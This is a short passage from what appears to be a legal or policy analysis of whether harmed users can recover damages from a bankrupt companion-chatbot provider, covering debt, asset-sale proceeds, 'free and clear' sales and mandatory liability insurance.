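A provider can pay these sums only if it is solvent. Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The two winning bids, including Disney's $20 million, total just over $52 million, and bankruptcy costs usually come out of the proceeds first. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so users harmed under the old owner may be unable to bring claims against the new one.

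Ruth would do better to bring a claim against the seller, or to claim the commission itself if she could show that the provider held it for her and that the money was still identifiable. Lawmakers could also require providers of companion chatbots to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how an assistant treats lonely customers before setting a premium, although many policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing.
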